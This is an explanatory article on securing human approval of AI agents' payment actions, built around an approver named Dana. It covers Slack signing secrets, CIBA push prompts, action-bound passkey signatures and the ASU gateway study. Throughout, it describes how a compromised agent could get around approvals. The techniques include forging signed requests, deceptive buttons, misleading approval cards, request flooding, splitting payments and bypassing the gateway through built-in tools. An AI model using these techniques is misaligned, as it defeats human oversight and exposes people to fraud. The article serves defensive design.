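With Slack, the agent must not have the signing secret either. HMAC uses the same secret to create and check a signature, so an agent that had it could write a request containing Dana's ID and the current time, sign it and approve its own payment. Slack suggests keeping the secret in an environment variable, a setting that programs read when they start. An agent that can run commands on the same machine may also be able to read it, so the approval server should run somewhere else. The risk is greater in n8n,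 where one Slack app serves the whole installation, so a leaked secret could let someone forge approvals for every workflow that uses the app.

Outlook's tokens avoid this weakness because Microsoft signs them with a private key, and the approval server needs only the public key to check them. Slack also supports mutual TLS as a defence, in which Slack proves its identity with a certificate when it connects. An agent with only the signing secret would not have that certificate. If a front-end server checks the certificate and passes the result on in a header, it must make sure the sender didn't add that header.

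Even without the secret, an agent that can post messages through the approval app could send Dana a button labeled "View invoice" with its value set to approve payment 4821. If Dana pressed it, Slack would send a genuine request with her real ID. Line 5 of the procedure would stop the request because the button is in a different message from the one the server saved. But line 5 wouldn't help if the agent could edit the saved message, so the agent should use a separate Slack app for its own messages.

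The text on the card may also come from the agent. Relevance AI's *Slack Tool Approval* (2026) describes native approvals that show the tool and its parameters, which is safer than showing only the agent's summary. But parameters can be hard to understand. In the n8n forum thread *New human-in-the-loop capabilities add fine-grained control*, deeKay93 pointed out that a request to delete an email contains only the message's ID, while the approver needs to see the subject and sender. The AI could write that description, but deeKay93 preferred to look up the details without the AI to avoid mix-ups.

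Dana has the same problem if the agent's tool call identifies the supplier only as `vendor_318`. The approval server should look up the supplier's name and bank account in the company's records and write the approval card itself. If the agent writes the card, it could name a supplier Dana trusts while `vendor_318` belongs to someone else, and Slack's record would correctly show that she pressed Approve.

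## Push prompts and passkey signatures tied to the exact action

When Dana presses Approve in Slack, the request to the approval server identifies her account and payment 4821, but not the payee or amount. Anyone who questions the decision later has to rely on the company's own database to find out what payment 4821 was.

Dana's phone can provide stronger evidence that she approved the payment. The simpler method is a push prompt, which the company's sign-in service sends to her enrolled phone. The company can also have the phone sign a code computed from the payee, the account and the $4,800 amount, so the approval stops working if any of them changes.

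### Asking on a separate device

In an ordinary sign-in, a website sends the person's browser to an identity provider, which checks who they are and sends the browser back. This doesn't suit an agent that proposes a payment while Dana is away from her computer. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) defines a standard for such cases, known as CIBA. A program contacts the identity provider directly, and the provider asks the person on another device. The paper's examples include a bank teller identifying a customer and a shopper using a phone to authorise a payment at a till. South suggests CIBA for agents because an agent may need permission hours after someone gave it a task.

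For Dana's payment, the sequence would be:

1. At 10:41 the approval server sends a POST request to the identity provider. The server proves its own identity and names Dana with exactly one hint, such as her email address or a token from an earlier sign-in.
2. The provider replies immediately with `auth_req_id`, an unguessable identifier for this request, and a time limit.
3. The provider prompts Dana on her enrolled phone and can show a short "binding message" that identifies the request.
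4. Dana confirms her identity on the phone, then approves or refuses.
5. The approval server gets the result. If Dana approved, this includes an ID token, which identifies her, and an access token, which permits the action.

The server can receive the result by poll, ping or push, and the company chooses one when it registers the server with the provider. In poll mode, the server requests the result repeatedly, waiting at least five seconds between requests by default. In ping mode, the provider notifies the server when the result is ready, and the server fetches it. In push mode, the provider sends the tokens directly to the server.

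For ping and push, the server includes a secret in its first request, and the provider returns it to prove that the message is genuine. A forged ping would gain an attacker little, because the server still fetches the tokens from the provider. A push message carries the tokens, so the provider must also put the request's identifier and a hash of the access token in the ID token, which lets the server detect tokens that belong to a different request.

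CIBA lets the identity provider choose the channel. A prompt in an enrolled app has no link for a mail scanner to open or for Dana to forward. If the provider texted her a link instead, it would need the same protection as any other approval link.

The time limit may be short. It is 120 seconds in the standard's example, so Dana would miss the prompt if she were in a meeting. The server can request a longer limit, but the provider doesn't have to grant it. The company could instead email her that a payment is waiting and send the prompt only when she opens the approval page.

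The approval server, not the agent, should contact the provider, because the program that does so also chooses whom to ask. An agent with the server's credentials could name a colleague who approves everything. Even when the server makes the request, it should check that the ID token belongs to someone on the approver list.

### Push fatigue and number matching

In a push fatigue attack, an attacker who can trigger prompts keeps sending them until the recipient taps Approve by mistake or to make them stop. The usual advice for sign-ins is to refuse any prompt you didn't start. Dana can't follow that advice because the agent starts all its payment requests, so a genuine prompt is as unexpected as a fraudulent one.

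CIBA's binding message was meant for situations where a person can see two devices. Fernandez and colleagues describe it as something both devices display, such as the code `W4SCT`, so the person can see that they belong to the same transaction. A shopper, for example, can compare the code on the till with the one on the phone. Dana has no second display to compare the code with, so she learns nothing from it.

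Others use the message to explain the request. South says it can give people context about the agent's action. ConnectID's (2026) rules for sharing identity details through CIBA require the message and define it as a "human-readable purpose statement". For Dana, this might be "Pay vendor_318 $4,800". This is more useful than a code, but the original standard recommends a short message in plain characters, which leaves little room for an account number. The program making the request also writes the message, so Dana would get a false description if a compromised agent controlled the text.

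Many sign-in apps reduce push fatigue with number matching. The sign-in screen shows a number, and the person has to type it into their phone to approve, so a reflexive tap isn't enough. This would work for Dana if the approval page displayed the number, since she would have to open the page first. However, an attacker could still start a request and persuade her to enter the number, for example by phoning her and pretending to be from IT. Entering the right number also doesn't show that she read the payee's name.

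With CIBA's optional "user code" defence, the program must ask the person for a secret code before the provider will contact their phone, and it must not store the code. This would stop an agent from sending Dana prompts overnight, but it would also block genuine requests until she was there to enter the code.

### Putting the payee and amount in the request

An access token traditionally carries a broad permission called a scope, such as `payments`. If Dana's approval produced a token with that scope, whoever held the token might be able to pay anyone. RFC 9396, a 2023 standard by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell called Rich Authorization Requests, lets a program ask for something more specific in a field called `authorization_details`. For the supplier payment, it might contain:

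```json
[{
  "type": "supplier_payment",
  "payee": "vendor_318",
  "account": "(the supplier's account number)",
  "amount": "4800.00",
  "currency": "USD"
}]
```

The standard requires the `type` field, and the company and its identity provider agree on the fields for that type. The approval server includes the details in its CIBA request. The provider shows them to Dana and attaches them to the access token, and the payment service refuses any payment that doesn't match them.

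Unlike a binding message, which is text for a person, these details are data that software can check, so the identity provider should generate the text on Dana's phone from them. If it displayed only the binding message, Dana could read "$4,800" while the token permitted $48,000.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) points out two limits of this combination. The requesting server supplies the details, and the result is a bearer token, which works for whoever has it. Dana doesn't sign the details, so the company's evidence that she approved them is the identity provider's record. The payment service must also accept the token only once, or someone could use a copy to release another $4,800 before the token expires.

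### Dynamic linking

European payment rules address a similar weakness in one-time codes. Suppose a bank texts Dana a code to confirm a transfer. If the code only proves that she has the phone, malware on her computer could change the payee before she enters the code, and the bank would still approve the altered transfer.

A 2018 European Commission regulation requires "dynamic linking" for remote payments. As Kodathala and colleagues summarise it, the authentication code must be linked to the amount and the payee, the payer must see both while authenticating, and changing either must invalidate the code.

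The regulation covers payers authenticating to banks and other payment providers, so Dana's company doesn't meet or break it just by choosing an approval gate for its agent. But the company can apply the same rule to its own approvals and cover more than the payee and amount. A payment also includes the supplier's account, the currency and perhaps a date. Other agent actions may have no payee or amount. An approval to send an email, for instance, should cover every recipient and the whole text.

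### A passkey signature over the payment

A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys that a device creates for one website. The website keeps the public key, and the private key stays in the person's device or password manager. To sign Dana in, the website sends a random challenge. She unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint or PIN, and her phone signs the challenge together with the website's address. The website can use the public key to check this signature but not to create one. If a fake sign-in page passed Dana's signature on to the real website, the website would reject it because the signed address would be wrong.

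The challenge can also include a commitment to a particular action. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway called ASU (Agent Step-Up) that works this way. It runs on a separate computer from the agent and holds the agent's riskier tool calls until someone approves them. In simplified form, it would compute the challenge for Dana's payment like this:

```text
action    = {"account": "...", "amount": "4800.00", "currency": "USD",
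             "payee": "vendor_318", "tool": "pay_supplier"}
digest    = SHA-256(action)
challenge = SHA-256({purpose, digest, approval ID, nonce, grant})
```

The purpose stops a signature Dana made for something else, such as signing in, from counting as an approval. The nonce is a random value that the gateway uses only once. The grant is empty unless Dana ticks "allow similar", which lets the agent repeat the action within limits that she also signs.

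At 10:50 Dana opens the approval page on her phone, reads the payment details and unlocks her passkey. The gateway checks the signature, the website's address and the phone's confirmation that it verified her. It then marks the approval as used and runs the action it saved earlier. The table shows what would happen if something changed after she signed, assuming the server also recomputes the digest just before paying.

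| Change after Dana signs | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent resubmits the payment as $48,000 | The digest is different, so the gateway refuses and pays nothing |
| The agent resubmits it with another account number | The same |
| Someone edits the saved account number | The saved action no longer matches the signed digest, so the payment stops |
| The agent presents the signature for another $4,800 invoice | The approval ID and nonce are different, so the signature fails |
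| The agent presents the same approval again | The gateway has already marked it as used |
| The agent rewrites its explanation of the payment | The payment goes ahead, because the explanation isn't part of the action |

Every program that computes the digest must write the action exactly the same way. Python normally writes the number 4800.0 with the decimal, while JavaScript writes 4800. Their SHA-256 digests would not match, so a genuine approval would fail. ASU uses RFC 8785, a standard format that specifies such details. Storing the amount as text, as above, also avoids this mismatch.

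With a passkey, someone who could edit both the saved payment and the log would still need a new signature from Dana's phone to get a changed payment through. An outside auditor who has Dana's public key can check the signature without trusting the company's server. An HMAC doesn't offer this, because the same key creates and checks it. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes an earlier gateway that used HMACs for its receipts, and the later paper lists this as one of the gaps it set out to close.

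The auditor still has to know that the public key is Dana's. If the gateway let anyone register the first passkey for an approver, the agent could register its own in her name. ASU requires a one-time token for the first registration, and the company must deliver that token through another channel. Many passkeys also sync between a person's devices, so someone who breaks into the syncing account might be able to use them. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) recommends that approvers use passkeys tied to one device.

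### When the facts change after approval

A digest covers the action's arguments but not the data they refer to. Suppose the payment identifies the supplier only as `vendor_318`, and the payment service looks up the bank account when it sends the money. If someone changed the supplier's account at 10:55, the digest would still match and the $4,800 would go to the new account. Including the account number in the action prevents this.

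Other changes need a separate check, such as a colleague paying the same invoice by hand after Dana approves it, or the company suspending the supplier. Teaching slides from UT Austin show an approval that expires after 15 minutes and works only once. Just before running the action, the program compares the digest, then rechecks that the conditions the person reviewed still hold. According to the slides, if anything has changed, the program should stop, prepare a new request and "never silently stretch the old approval". For Dana's payment, the server should at least check that the invoice is still unpaid.

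### What Dana sees and what her phone signs

When Dana unlocks her passkey, her phone asks her to confirm that she wants to use it for the approval site. The phone doesn't show her the payment, and the challenge it signs is only a hash. She sees the payment only on the web page, so the page could show her $4,800 while her phone signed an approval for $48,000.

Kodathala and colleagues examined this with Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols mathematically. ASU's main guarantees hold only if the approval page accurately shows the payment it asks the phone to sign. When they removed that assumption, Tamarin found the attack. The signature still proved that the approver's device had signed a particular digest, but not that the approver had seen the action the digest represented.

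Dana might therefore have a fair defence if the company produced her signature on a fraudulent payment. The company would need to show that its approval page was working properly at the time. It should keep the page's code away from the agent and from anyone who benefits from the payments.

The agent can also mislead Dana if it writes the text on the page. Kodathala and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to email a report to their boss. A compromised agent adds a hidden copy to another address and leaves this out of its description. The researchers showed the request to 15 language models acting as automated approvers. All 15 approved it when they saw only the agent's description, but refused when they saw a card listing both recipients, which the gateway had generated from the actual tool call.

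ASU's card follows rules meant to prevent such omissions. It names every recipient or payee in the title and shows each value exactly as the tool will use it. It makes invisible characters visible. It also shortens long values, with a button to show the rest, so the agent can't push an important detail off the screen. Names chosen by the agent appear in a separate section so the agent can't pass them off as the gateway's own labels. The agent's explanation is in a closed box marked as untrusted.

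### How agent software handles approvals

Agent developers usually build on a runtime, a software library that runs the agent's tool calls and can pause them for approval. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten runtimes. They ran tests on nine, using a stand-in for the language model, and reviewed the code of the tenth. In eight approval mechanisms, they could measure whether the approval was tied to the exact action:

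| Result | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Approval tied to the action | OpenAI Agents SDK, AutoGen's approval for running code, the Model Context Protocol's Python library |
| Partly tied | Google's Agent Development Kit |
| Not tied | LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI, CrewAI's check before a tool call |

Google's kit rejected a mismatched approval, but someone who could edit the stored session could still replace the arguments. In the four mechanisms that failed, other software could change the arguments between approval and action. The researchers rated CrewAI's gap low severity. If Dana's company used one of these mechanisms without further checks, she could approve $4,800 and the agent could pay a different amount.

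Tying an approval to an action doesn't ensure that the approver understands the action. The Model Context Protocol's library passed because it keeps the arguments on the server. But its form requests show whatever message the server writes, and in one test, payments of 10 and 10,000 to different accounts produced identical requests.

Single-use enforcement was also unreliable. Five mechanisms treated an approval as used during a normal run but accepted it again if someone restored the run to an earlier saved state. Dana's company could then pay the same $4,800 twice. Saving the used nonce where a restore doesn't affect it would prevent this.

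The researchers found no runtime that produced an approval record an outsider could verify, though they read the software's interfaces rather than testing it. They examined default behaviour, which a developer can change by saving the approved action separately, adding a nonce and allowing only a trusted service to resume the run.

### How well ASU worked in tests

Kodathala and colleagues then simulated attacks on ASU and several weaker designs and counted how often the harmful action went through. Simulated approvers, not people, decided on each request. One compared the whole card with the user's task and never missed a difference. Another read only the main fields and missed some differences at rates the researchers had chosen. A third believed the agent's description whenever it was visible.

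| Attack | Simulated approver | Success against a weaker design | Success against ASU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the arguments after approval | Misses some differences | 100%, when the approval covered a whole session | 0% |
| Describe the action falsely | Compares the whole card | 54%, when the agent wrote the card | 3% |
| Describe the action falsely | Believes the agent | 54%, when the agent wrote the card | 54%, or 5% without the agent's explanation |
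| Send many requests | Misses some differences | 100%, when there were no limits on requests | 45% to 60% |

The first result is the most dependable because it follows from the design. If the gateway refuses any action that doesn't match the approved digest, an action with changed arguments can't run, however careless the approver is.

The drop from 54% to 3% depends much more on the approver. The researchers describe the approver who compares everything as better than any person. The remaining 3% came from actions that the gateway's policy allowed without approval. ASU's accurate card made no difference to an approver who trusted the agent's words, as long as the agent's explanation was also on the screen. A company could therefore leave that explanation off Dana's approval page, or at least put it where she has to look for it.

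The researchers also tested 15 language models from nine companies as automated approvers, a role that some deployed agents already give to a model. Each model judged 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that looked suspicious. The models refused 30% of the harmful requests with only the agent's description and 98% with ASU's card. But the card also raised their refusals of harmless requests from zero to 16%.

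Most of the wrong refusals came from a flaw in the test material. The researchers had used placeholders such as `<report placeholder>` instead of real text, and the card showed these to the models. Of 103 wrong refusals, 88 mentioned a placeholder. Without those 88, the rate would have been about 2%. The same flaw can't explain the improvement in catching attacks. Even if the researchers had counted a refused attack as a miss whenever the refusal mentioned a placeholder, the models would still have caught 92% of attacks.

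These figures don't show how often Dana would catch a false request. Even with them, a model wouldn't be a suitable replacement for her, because the company wants a particular person to be accountable for the payment. A model could reasonably act as an extra check that flags suspicious requests before she sees them.

Using a separate phone made no measurable difference in the tests. ASU performed the same as an accurate confirmation on the agent's own computer in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed because only ASU offered "allow similar". This was almost inevitable, because no test compromised the computer's display. A phone would still help if malware controlled that computer. The phone also provides a signature that an auditor can check, a benefit the attack tests didn't measure.

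The "allow similar" option helped or hurt depending on the approver. In a test where the agent tried to reuse a permission for a new recipient, the option cut the agent's success rate from 20% to 0% with an approver who missed some differences. With an approver who sometimes approved without reading, it raised the rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval also covered later actions.

### Why limits don't stop repeated requests

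ASU allows one pending request per session and three per user. It merges identical requests, limits each session to six calls a minute, and locks the agent out after three refusals. The attack still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, because each remaining request gave the approver another chance to make a mistake.

Suppose Dana misses one fraudulent payment request in five, and each attempt is independent. If the gateway locks the agent out after three refusals, the chance that she approves at least one fraudulent request is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Without the lockout, that chance would exceed 99% after 30 attempts. To keep the risk below 5% with three attempts, Dana could miss no more than one fraudulent request in 60.

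Flooding could be measured in seven mechanisms, and none of them limited approval requests within a run. In five runtimes, a single model response created 20 pending approvals.

Sending fewer prompts may help, but only if the company asks about the right actions. In another simulation, approvers became more likely to approve with each prompt. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the gateway sent prompts about everything, 62% when it sent none, and 31% when it sent them only about amounts and new payees. The difference between 35% and 31% isn't a reason to choose one policy over the other, because the researchers made up the rate at which approvers tired, and changing it changed which policy did best.

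The gateway also has to add up small payments. An agent that needed approval only above $100 could send the $4,800 in 48 payments of $100. In the researchers' test, an agent trying to reach a $500 goal with ten $50 payments always succeeded when there was no total limit and never did when the gateway limited the total over time.

### Signed mandates and action-bound approvals in other systems

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a standard for purchases by AI agents. As Kodathala and colleagues describe it, the buyer sees the purchase on a trusted screen and signs a "mandate" for it, usually with a key held in their device's hardware. A buyer who won't be present can sign an open mandate that limits what the agent may buy. In their tests, AP2 rejected every attempt to change the payee or amount beyond what the mandate allowed.

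The weaknesses were in the parts that AP2 leaves to developers. Its sample approval card shows a name the merchant chooses, while the mandate checks the merchant's ID, so two payees can look the same to the buyer. A total spending limit works only if the developer keeps track of earlier payments. For Dana's supplier, the card should show the account number or another detail that a fraudulent supplier can't copy.

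Microsoft's approval design, ADR 0030, is part of its Agent Governance Toolkit, which Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes as an open-source project for enforcing policy on agents' tool calls. The project accepted the design in June 2026. According to Kodathala and colleagues, the design computes a digest of the whole action, lets each approval work once and stops the action if any check fails. It doesn't accept a language model's answer as the human approval. They considered it the strongest outside design they tested.

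Microsoft's design doesn't include the approver's signature, so an auditor would have to rely on the company's log as evidence that Dana approved the payment. It leaves the approval screen and request limits to the developer, and the researchers could open 50 pending requests without hitting a limit. They also found the number-format problem described above. Three of five sample numbers would have produced a different digest in a program that followed RFC 8785. That mismatch would block a genuine action but not release a false one.

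In Ganesan's design, the service that carries out the action checks the approver's signature itself, so Dana's bank could refuse the payment if her approval was missing, even if someone had broken into her company's approval server. Ganesan hasn't built a full version, and the bank would have to support it. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual IETF proposal and not an internet standard, describes a receipt that an approver signs with their own key for one exact action.

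These checks protect only the routes where developers install them. According to *ADR-132* (2026), a design record in the documentation of the website management system TYPO3, the software checked a digest when someone approved an agent's action on one screen, but another screen didn't supply the digest. If the software failed to save an approval, it could also carry out the action anyway, leaving no record of who had approved it. Under the design record's new rule, the action stops if the software can't save the decision.

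An agent may also be able to bypass the approval gate. Kodathala tested an earlier gateway with two runtimes whose built-in tools were still switched on, and the model used those tools without going through the gateway. If Dana's agent can log in to the company's bank account through a browser, it can pay the supplier without asking her for a signature, so only the approval server should have the bank credentials.
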